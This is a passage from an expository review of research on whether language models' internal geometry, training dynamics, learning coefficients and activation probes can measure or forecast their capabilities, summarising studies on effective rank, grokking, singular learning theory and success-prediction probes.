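To separate geometry from the other differences between public models, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained their own. They built 108 small models in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on 8 to 128 billion tokens of text. At each size they varied five things:

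- the amount of training text
- the batch size, which is the number of text sequences the model processes before each update
- the weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero
- the learning rate
- how far the learning rate falls by the end of training

They mainly studied the output matrix, which converts the last representation into a score for every token. Earlier studies of Pythia had linked a low effective rank in this matrix to poor performance. In the new models, too, a higher rank generally went with a lower prediction error, but 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same error had effective ranks ranging from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

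The training settings explain much of this. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the error was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, common words dominate each update and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank, yet the two smallest model sizes performed best with weak decay. Changing the learning rate changed the error considerably but barely changed the rank. Keeping the learning rate relatively high until the end of training preserved a high rank but made the models worse.

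The team then calculated rank correlations between effective rank and prediction error, with different adjustments for how the models were trained. A negative value means models with higher effective rank tended to have lower error.

| Adjusted for | Output matrix | Final representations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Size and amount of text, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Size and amount of text, by a scaling law | −0.72 | 0.73 |
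| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without adjustment, models with a high-rank output matrix tend to perform better, while models with high-rank representations tend to perform worse. Adjusting for all the training settings nearly removes both correlations, though the paper reports the adjusted figure for the output matrix as −0.13 in one place and −0.26 in another. Only the scaling-law adjustment leaves much of the relation, which Kulkarni and colleagues take to mean that the geometry contains some information beyond size and data. However, linear regression on the same two quantities removes most of the relation, so the scaling law may simply have fitted these models badly.

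Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether geometry improves predictions of a model's error. They predicted each model's error from its size, compute and amount of text, then added one geometric measure at a time. The best of five measures explained only about 3% more of the variance. None was reliable across the other tests, which covered unfamiliar text, fine-tuning and how much a model forgets when fine-tuned.

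They also revisited the finding that Pythia-14M gets worse late in its training, just as the rank of its output matrix drops sharply. When they trained a model of the same size with the same settings and almost the same design, neither change occurred. Another version, trained on less text in small batches, ended with a much lower rank but did not get worse, so a low rank is not enough to cause the decline.

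Effective rank did help with the narrower question of how well models work when their weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. The smallest models with very low ranks performed much worse after this change, including some that had performed well before. Rank may therefore help detect a kind of fragility that ordinary accuracy does not show.

The study's main weakness is that its models are small. DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 9,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them. The fully adjusted correlation was about zero at 4 million parameters and −0.48 at 75 million, the only size at which it was statistically significant. With 18 models per size, this difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the relation strengthens as models grow. The study also did not examine the middle layers. It is good evidence against using effective rank as a general score, but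 a similar experiment with large models might give a different result.

### Does scale change every subject in the same way?

Even if geometry did track ability in larger models, it might do so only for some subjects. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they reasoned step by step about law, science, mathematics and programming. Anderson collected over 25,000 reasoning sequences and counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the final-layer vectors.

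For law, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For science it fell only from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it stayed at 501. For programming, the main change was that the vectors separated into clearer clusters. Anderson concludes that greater scale reorganises the geometry of some kinds of reasoning but not others.

The comparison covers only two models, which differ in release (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) as well as size. The value 501 also appears three times, which is suspicious. If it is an upper limit of the measurement, the constant figure for mathematics means nothing. Taken at face value, though, the results count against a geometric measure of generality, because the larger Llama is considerably better at mathematics but has the same number of dimensions for it. Anderson estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 for every subject in both models.

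### Do stronger models come to resemble one another?

Researchers can also compare the clouds of two models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, a model's similarity to strong models might indicate its own strength.

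The comparison works even if the two models have different axes. Researchers run the same texts through both, calculate the distance between every pair of points within each model, and check whether the pairs rank in the same order by distance in both. If one model places "violin" closer to "cello" than to "gravel", the other should too.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, did this for ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. For activations in the middle layers, the average rank correlation between models was 0.62. Picozzi then used the output probabilities instead. If a model gives token $a$ the probability $p_a$ after one text and $q_a$ after another, the distance between the two texts is

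$$2\arccos \sum_a \sqrt{p_a q_a},$$

which is zero when the probabilities are identical. By this measure the average correlation was 0.88.

Agreement between models' outputs is partly inevitable. Two models that predicted the same language perfectly would give the same probabilities, so all the distances computed from those probabilities would match. Picozzi extends this to imperfect models, proving a limit on how far they can differ that depends on their prediction errors. Output agreement is therefore mainly evidence that models predict text well, which researchers can measure more simply, and it comes from behaviour rather than internals. Good prediction does not guarantee that models' activations agree, because the activations' coordinates are partly arbitrary.

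Some evidence suggests that the shared structure extends beyond text. Picozzi found a correlation of 0.39 between the distances in two language models and those in a vision model trained without language. Most of the correlation remained after an adjustment for how often words occur together. But similarity to other models is a flawed measure of ability among the strongest models, because a new model that learned a distinction all the others lacked would become less like them.

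### Comparisons with people and brains

Human writing provides a reference point that doesn't depend on other models. Picozzi compared models' continuations of 512 sentences with human-written ones. The average squared distance in meaning between the two fell from about 0.34 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.30 for one with 2.8 billion. The trend also held for new data from five stories. This is a modest improvement for a fortyfold increase in size, and it concerns word choice, not reasoning or problem-solving.

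Neuroscientists make a similar comparison with brain activity. Volunteers read or listen to sentences in a scanner, and researchers fit a linear formula that predicts each brain region's response from a model's activations for the same sentences. The better the formula predicts responses to new sentences, the more brain-like they consider the model. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Antonello and Cheng in which the most brain-like layers were those where intrinsic dimension peaked.

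Brain similarity seems to track language skill more than general ability. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and compared them with the human language network, the brain regions that specialise in language. Similarity rose with the models' command of grammar but was less closely related to their world knowledge and reasoning, which went on improving. The link between similarity and skill at predicting the next word also faded once models surpassed human proficiency in language. Brain similarity is therefore likely to be least informative about the strongest models of 2026.

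## Can internal measurements show an ability forming during training?

Most of the measures so far compare finished models. During training, developers also save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and test them to see which abilities have appeared. Test scores can stay flat for a long time and then jump. If the mechanism behind an ability builds up gradually before the jump, internal measurements might detect it before the scores rise.

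### A network that memorises first

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described a pattern called grokking in small transformers trained on simple mathematical tasks. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later, and often suddenly, they got the new ones right too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one such network. It has a single layer and adds numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 126, or once around the clock plus 13, so the answer is 13. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. Accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes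 through the training set), then rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network adds by rotation. For a whole number $k$, write $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network first turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$. The attention and MLP steps then combine them with school trigonometry,

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$

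and a similar formula for the sine, where $\theta + \varphi$ is the angle for the sum $a + b$. Finally, the output matrix gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

This network uses five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would not be enough, because some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, since $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost one full turn. With all five terms weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's outputs, performance dropped to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

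### The signal before the jump

The team then applied two measures to the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies are kept in its outputs, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them has little effect on a network that has only memorised its examples, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the general rotation method.

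| Epochs | Training error | Test error | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Excluded loss started to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test error dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general method was already forming during that time, but noise from the memorised answers obscured it. Test performance improved only once weight decay had removed the memorised answers.

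This is a good demonstration that an internal measure can change before a test score does, but this measure could be built only after training. The five key frequencies, out of 56 possible ones, came from the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to remove, or even to look at frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures this way, from the completed mechanism. Networks can also learn the same task in different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", and a measure built around one may not suit the other.

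Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that don't require the list of key frequencies. The first, how unevenly the weights are spread over all the frequencies, rose sharply only when the test error fell, so it gave little warning. The second, the sum of the squared weights, fell during the long plateau, but that alone does not show what the network is learning, or that it is learning anything useful.

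The team also could not say in advance when the jump would come. A later theory by Vikrant Varma and colleagues does make some predictions. It treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Weight decay favours the general circuit because it gets the same results with smaller weights. The researchers predicted from this, and then confirmed, that a network can "ungrok", or return to memorisation, if its training continues on too few examples.

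The long gap between training and test performance may be specific to such experiments. Nanda and colleagues found that it disappeared when they used enough training data, and that their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Large language models are trained on far more varied data, so their abilities may form without such a long plateau in test performance.

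### Measuring how tightly the data hold the weights

A measure that required no prior knowledge of the mechanism would avoid the problem of hindsight. The main candidate is the local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It measures how freely the weights can change before the model's error rises.

Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, $L(w)$ the average error with weights $w$, and $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ the increase in error. Write $V(\epsilon)$ for the volume of nearby weight settings where this increase is at most $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

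$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. Three hypothetical models, each with two weights, $x$ and $y$, illustrate what $\lambda$ measures. Both weights can range from −1 to 1, and both are zero after training.

If $K = x^2 + y^2$, the settings with an increase of at most $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$.

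If $K = x^2$, the model doesn't use $y$. The region is a strip $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ wide and 2 long, so its area is $4\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$.

If $K = x^2y^2$, either weight can move freely as long as the other stays at zero. The condition is $|xy| \le \sqrt{\epsilon}$, which gives a cross-shaped region along the two axes with area

$$4\left(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\epsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{x}\,dx\right) = 4\,\epsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

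The exponent is again 1/2, but the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. This case can arise from redundancy. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an output $a + b - ab$ with both weights trained to 1. Setting one weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If the weights move to $1+x$ and $1+y$, the output becomes $1 - xy$ and the squared error is $x^2y^2$.

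In a model with $d$ weights that all matter independently, $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ works like an effective number of weights. Unlike many data-free metrics, the coefficient is in theory unaffected by rescaling, because measuring $x$ in different units multiplies the volume by a constant and doesn't change the exponent. But the coefficient depends on the data, because $L$ is the error on particular examples.

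### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a billion weights. Researchers instead draw random weight settings near $w^*$ and average the increase in error:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\Big), \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. A larger $\beta$ penalises error more strongly, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the draws closer to the trained weights. A program produces the draws by repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce error, pulling them slightly towards $w^*$ and adding random noise.

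To see why the average works as a count, suppose the error rises as $\tfrac12\mu x^2$ in one direction. The draws spread out less if the curvature $\mu$ is large, and the two effects partly cancel. That direction contributes

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

to the estimate, which is close to 1/2 for a steep direction and close to 0 for a flat one. The settings determine what counts as steep. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$ for language models, so a direction with $\mu = 10$ would count for half of its full share. They acknowledge that their estimates change with $\beta$ and may be systematically biased.

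### Compression as a check

A model that leaves many directions free should tolerate coarse rounding of its weights. Suppose we round each of $d$ weights to a grid with spacing $h$. For the error to rise by no more than $\epsilon$, a grid cell of volume $h^d$ should fit inside the region of volume $\epsilon^\lambda$, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The grid then needs about

$$\log_2 \frac1h = \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

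bits per weight. With $\epsilon = 1/256$, the first imaginary model needs 4 bits for each of its two weights. The second needs an average of 2, because it can ignore $y$.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints from step 2,000 to 90,000, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the error by no more than 0.5. Models with larger coefficients needed finer rounding. Over a long stretch of training, the relation was nearly linear, and a linear fit explained at least 98% of the variance.

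The result supports the idea that the estimates measure some kind of complexity. However, the coefficient and the fineness of the grid both rise during training, and plotting fineness against the training step gives similar curves. So within a single training run, the number of steps may predict compressibility about as well as the coefficient does.

### More learning or more memorising?

In all but the three smallest Pythia models, the coefficient rose smoothly through training as the models got better at predicting text. But the theory does not imply that a rising coefficient means growing ability. For an idealised Bayesian learner, the expected error on new data exceeds the minimum by about $\lambda/n$, so when two solutions fit equally well, the one with the *smaller* coefficient should generalise better.

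The modular addition network shows why. It would need about 6.8 bits to memorise each of its roughly 3,830 training answers as an unrelated fact, or about 26,000 bits in total. A general rule for addition takes a few lines of code and covers all 12,769 questions. We should therefore expect complexity to fall as such a network drops its memorised answers and becomes more capable. Alice's 300 memorised routes would also take up more room than Beth's map, though the map is more useful in an unfamiliar town.

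A language model learns grammar and methods of calculation while also memorising song lyrics and politicians' birthdays, and all of these can raise the coefficient. Urdshals and colleagues point out that memorisation takes up a large fraction of a model's capacity, and that much of what is memorised may be irrelevant to a particular capability. Even if researchers measured the error only on mathematics problems, a higher coefficient might reflect either a better method or more memorised solutions. To tell which, they would have to test the model on new problems or find the mechanism it uses.

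### Brackets in a billion-parameter model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient alongside the structure and behaviour of transformers in two training settings, and described the link it found as preliminary evidence. Ji and colleagues went further by checking the geometry against a mechanism they had identified separately. They used one language model, Pythia-1B, and one artificial task, supplying the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of four types. By the end of training, the model's first choice was correct 59.5% of the time, or 86% of the time when they considered only the four closing brackets.

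Using interventions alone, Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks) to a circuit that tracks open brackets and determines which type to close next. When they deleted the activation directions that encode the open brackets, accuracy fell from 61% to 15%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 58 to 63%.

They then measured the geometry of each component by varying its weights and holding the rest fixed. At the final checkpoint, removing components with larger coefficient estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, though that test had 177 positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and the team had not identified the circuit used in natural text. At the settings they used, the estimate ranked components almost exactly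 as the total curvature of the error does, which is a simpler quantity, so sampling added almost nothing to the ranking.

To study learning, the team followed all 144 components through 154 checkpoints. After adjusting for the model's overall error, the size of the weights and the training step, they found that changes in a component's curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced the component's own removal effect with the median for the whole model. Most of the signal was therefore a trend that the components shared, which would not help anybody locate a new mechanism.

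Another version of the estimate, which counts how many directions the data constrain, was more specific to each component. The correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it, where the estimate was most needed. According to Ji and colleagues, a circuit component becomes more influential by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so the count barely changes.

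Redundancy among heads was also a problem, since removing all eight first-layer heads at once did far more damage than the separate removals added together. The heads' summed curvature tracked the separate effects over time (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

One measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the removal effects. It records how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. This is nearly a small-scale version of removal, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

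Ji and colleagues also found a serious fault in the usual sampling method. With the settings from their first survey, the draws typically moved the weights by nearly five times their normal size. For the full model, this raised the error from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing at random among all the tokens. The samples therefore described the surroundings of a model that no longer worked. Settings from a standard software package moved the weights by about three times their normal size or more, and usually gave negative coefficients, which are impossible in theory. Urdshals and colleagues used different settings and a modified sampler, so their results may not have this fault, but this needs checking.

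The larger gap for early warning is that the study compares changes over the same interval and does not test whether the geometry changes first. Over the long run, the faulty sampler's output rose along with the model's internal record of how far back the last open bracket is (a correlation of 0.46 after adjustments). But from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation was only 0.02, so the sampler's output would not have shown when that record was forming.

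### Forecasting an ability without a name

None of these studies attempts to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. The first difficulty is choosing the data. Suppose a new skill affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the error on those tokens by 2. The average error falls by 0.0002, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The directions that matter only for this skill also have very little curvature when averaged over all text, so they would barely affect the coefficient. Measuring on the right text would make the signal much clearer, but choosing that text requires guessing what the skill is.

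Probes have the same limitation. Nanda and colleagues cite work that found the game-playing program AlphaZero quickly learned many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. Researchers could look for these concepts because chess players had already named them.

One way around this might be to monitor every component without choosing a task, pick out those that are starting to matter, and look at the texts on which they matter most. People could then guess what the new structure is for and write a test for it. This would require automated methods, since Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work even for a one-layer network. It would also require measures that can detect a mechanism spread over redundant parts, as with Pythia's first-layer heads.

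Forecasting an ability also requires predicting when it will appear. At epoch 5,000, the modular addition network's excluded loss was rising, but no known threshold would have shown whether the jump was 500 or 50,000 epochs away. Larger models probably form many structures that never lead to a noticeable new ability, and each could cause a false alarm.

A convincing trial would therefore fix the measure and the rule for raising an alarm before training starts, apply them to runs not used to design them, and count false alarms as well as successes. It should also compare the alarms with forecasts based on compute and on smoother behavioural scores, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Such scores often improve steadily even when accuracy seems to jump. They would not have helped with the modular addition network, because its test error stayed high throughout the plateau.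 An internal measure could be most useful in cases like this.

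## Does a model carry a signal of which tasks it will solve?

Forecasting an ability that is still forming is difficult, but researchers can study the narrower question of whether a finished model will solve a given task. By the time a language model writes the first token of an answer, it has processed the whole question, and its activations at that point may predict whether the answer will be right. If they do, an evaluator could estimate how a model would do on thousands of tasks without having it answer them, including tasks whose answers are expensive to mark.

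### Training a probe on questions

The work begins with an ordinary test. Researchers give the model many questions, mark the answers, and record $y = 1$ for a success and $y = 0$ for a failure. For each question they also save one vector $h$ from the residual stream, at the end of the prompt, where attention has had the chance to gather information from every earlier token. A linear probe converts this vector into a probability of success,

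$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}},$$

where $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$. Training finds the $w$ that minimises

$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ y_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\Big] + \alpha \|w\|^2 .$$

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to what happened. The last term keeps the weights small so that the probe is less likely to fit the many accidental patterns in a vector with thousands of entries.

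Researchers therefore test the probe on questions it has not seen. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used 6,000 questions from the MATH benchmark to fit $w$ and another 1,500 to choose the layer, the token position and $\alpha$, then tested the chosen probe once on 5,000 more.

The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen solved question above a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose a probe gives two solved questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed ones 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs of a solved and a failed question are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

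### From facts to reasoning

In 2024 Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva introduced KEEN, an early method of this kind for estimating factual knowledge. Before the model produces any text, a probe reads its internal vectors for the name of a person, place or other entity and estimates how much the model knows about that entity. The estimates correlated with the share of questions about the entity that the model answered correctly, and with the accuracy of longer passages it wrote. Famous names are common in training text, so researchers have to check that a probe like this measures more than fame.

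*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that reason at length. It defines a model's capability boundary as the division between the questions the model solves and those it doesn't under a fixed test set-up. In four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, a linear classifier on the last token of the question separated solved from unsolved mathematics problems with 97 to 99% accuracy, before any reasoning had begun. Half of the problems were solved ones, so guessing would give 50%. Solved problems close to the boundary took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as other solved problems.

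Neither the benchmark a problem came from nor surface features such as length and notation explain the classifier's high accuracy. A control that used only the source of each problem was right 63 to 67% of the time, and one that used surface features was right 56 to 72% of the time. Accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the classifier within a single benchmark. It was 89 to 96% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, 70 to 89% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, and 77 to 94% on programming problems. Zhang and colleagues accept that their signal may partly reflect the difficulty of the question.

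### Hard for students, hard for the model

To separate difficulty for students from difficulty for a model, Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 questions from an American school mathematics contest. Each question has a difficulty score estimated from students' results, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of benchmarks. The team also measured each model's success rate over several attempts at every question. They then trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict difficulty for students and the other to predict the model's success.

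The probe predicted how difficult a question was for students better than it predicted the model's own success rate. Across three open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, two of them specialised in mathematics, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Student difficulty can be partly predicted without the model's internals, since a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.72 to 0.74.

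OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the three models, can reason with low, medium or high effort. More effort made it more accurate but made its successes harder to predict. In the table, the AUROC is for several mathematics benchmarks, where the model's answer is the most common of five attempts. The rank correlation is for its success rate on the contest questions.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, words only | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, words only |
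|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the success signal harder to extract from the activations. But the words-only classifier's scores also fall, and on the contest questions the probe's lead over it hardly changes (0.16, 0.19 and 0.15). A simpler explanation is that the remaining failures depend more on what happens during the reasoning and less on what is visible in the question. The estimates are also rough, because the team could run only five attempts per question with this model, compared with 50 for the smaller ones. One of the benchmarks used to calculate the AUROC has just 30 questions, and the model at high effort got two of them wrong.

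A small nonlinear probe recovered some of the lost AUROC at high effort, reaching 0.76. But on the contest questions its correlation was 0.11, much lower than the linear probe's.

As effort increased, the correlation between the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every level of effort, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. GPT-OSS-20B still wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it solved them reliably.

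A program can use these probes to send each question to the model in a pool with the highest $\hat p_i - \lambda c_i$, where $c_i$ is the cost of model $i$ and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most capable model in the pool at about 70% lower cost.

So the probe picks up more than how hard a question is for students. It could still be picking up only how hard the question is for most language models, which would tell us little about this model in particular.

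### High scores from difficulty alone

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how well a predictor can do using task difficulty alone. An AI agent tried to fix two faults in Django, a web software package, ten times each. It fixed one fault nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what happened in each attempt and simply assign it the success rate for its task, 0.9 or 0.1.

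Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, and the predictor orders these correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor orders the remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$, although the predictor does not distinguish successes from failures within either task.

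In large benchmarks almost all pairs come from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the overall AUROC as

$$A_{\text{pool}} = q\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs from the same model attempting the same task. In their collections of agent runs, $q$ was below 0.07%. On one collection, a predictor based only on how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

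They also trained probes on the activations of two open models after one to ten turns of work. Both models had attempted the same 500 programming tasks, ten times each. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The same procedure scored 1.000 when the team gave it a feature that revealed the outcome, so it could have found a strong signal. For the first model, the data rule out an AUROC above about 0.55 but not a weaker effect. Predictors based on the agents' recorded behaviour did better late in a run and worse for stronger agents.

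A probe that reads activations before the first token of the answer cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task, because the prompt is the same each time and so are the activations and the prediction. This is acceptable for a measure of generality, which depends on how often a model succeeds at a task, but it makes the success rate over many attempts a better target for the probe than the outcome of one. A high AUROC also needs to be compared with the AUROC of a prediction based on task difficulty alone.

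### What is particular to the model

If success depends mostly on difficulty that all models share, a probe adds information only when it detects where one model differs from the rest. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, based their measure on this difference. They tested 27 open models that take both images and text (2 to 31 billion parameters) and six proprietary ones on tasks such as counting objects, reading charts and judging depth.

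For task kind $a$, write $y_a$ for a model's accuracy, $p_a$ for a prediction of it, and $R_a$ for the average accuracy of the other open models. Kim and Moon fit two straight lines,

$$y_a = \alpha + \beta R_a + e_a, \qquad p_a = \alpha' + \beta' R_a + d_a,$$

and correlate the leftovers $d_a$ and $e_a$. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for instance, scored 76% at finding small details in large images, where the other models averaged 66%, and 52% at visual mathematics, where they averaged 57%. After the fit, these become departures of +8 and −5 points. A prediction that only follows what is hard for everyone gets a correlation of zero, however well it matches the model's accuracy.

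For three of the models, Kim and Moon trained a probe to predict the model's actual accuracy on a kind of task from its activations. They took the activations at the end of a prompt that described the kind of task, gave two examples, and asked the model to forecast its accuracy. On kinds of task left out of the training, the probe's predictions correlated with the departures at −0.38 for Qwen3.5-9B, −0.24 for Gemma-4-31B and +0.22 for GLM-4.6V-Flash, and none of these correlations was reliably above zero.

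They repeated the experiment with degraded images, such as blurred or low-resolution ones, and used the probe to predict accuracy under each condition. The probe worked for only one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, with a correlation of 0.44. But probes on the activations of the other two models predicted GLM's departures nearly as well, at 0.35 and 0.33. The signal was therefore probably in the prompts and available to all three models.

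This is the most direct test of the objection, and its result counts against the probes, but the test is small. Each probe learned from only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions, and Kim and Moon warn that failing to find the information does not prove it is absent. The prompts also described tasks in general, so probes on individual questions might do better. For text models, Kim and Moon cite separate work on single questions reporting that other models share much of what a model's activations reveal about whether its answers are correct.

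A clearer signal appeared once the models began to answer. For each kind of task, Kim and Moon had a model answer five questions and averaged the probability it gave to its own answers, without checking whether they were right. This average had a mean correlation of 0.26 with the model's departures, which rose to 0.36 when all the questions were used. Another model's probabilities on the same questions had almost no correlation with those departures. The models therefore contain some information about themselves that their answers to direct questions don't reveal. Here, that information came from output probabilities during an attempt, so the method is closer to a behavioural test than to reading internals.

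### From single questions to a profile

Predictions for single questions can be added up into an estimate of breadth. If kind $k$ has $n_k$ questions, the estimated accuracy on it is

$$\hat A_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in k} \hat p_i .$$

The list $\hat A_1, \dots, \hat A_K$ is a profile of what the model can do. The sum of its entries, each weighted by the importance of its kind of task, estimates the expected performance that Dhar and colleagues call generality.

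The profile requires calibrated probabilities as well as a good AUROC. The model must solve about 70% of the questions to which the probe assigns a probability of 0.7. Halving every probability would halve every entry in the profile, but the AUROC would stay the same because it depends only on how the questions are ranked. Lugoloobi and colleagues calibrate their probes on held-out questions, but these come from the same benchmark.

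Averaging a probe's predictions over many questions reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the probe's error on each question is random, with a typical size of 0.3, averaging over 900 questions reduces it to about $0.3/\sqrt{900} = 0.01$. If the probe overrates the model by 20 points on map questions, averaging over more of them won't reduce that error.

Kim and Moon's data show how much such a profile would have to add. Across the 27 open models and 11 kinds of task, the difficulty of each kind accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, and each model's overall accuracy accounted for 36%. The remaining 20% reflected particular models' strengths and weaknesses, which typically shifted accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Little of this was sampling noise. An evaluator who knows how other models did on each kind of task, and how good the new model is overall, can therefore already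 account for about four fifths of the variation. When Kim and Moon gave more weight to larger gaps in accuracy, the average of the other models identified the harder of two kinds in 94% of cases, while the models' own stated forecasts did so in 52%.

The open models' average predicts the order less well for unusual models. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it ordered only 70% of pairs correctly. When Kim and Moon switched on reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B, the share ordered correctly fell from 85% to 51%, because reasoning greatly improved the model's visual mathematics and so changed the order. Internal measures would be most useful for models like these, whose strengths do not follow the common pattern.

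### Do probes work on unfamiliar kinds of task?

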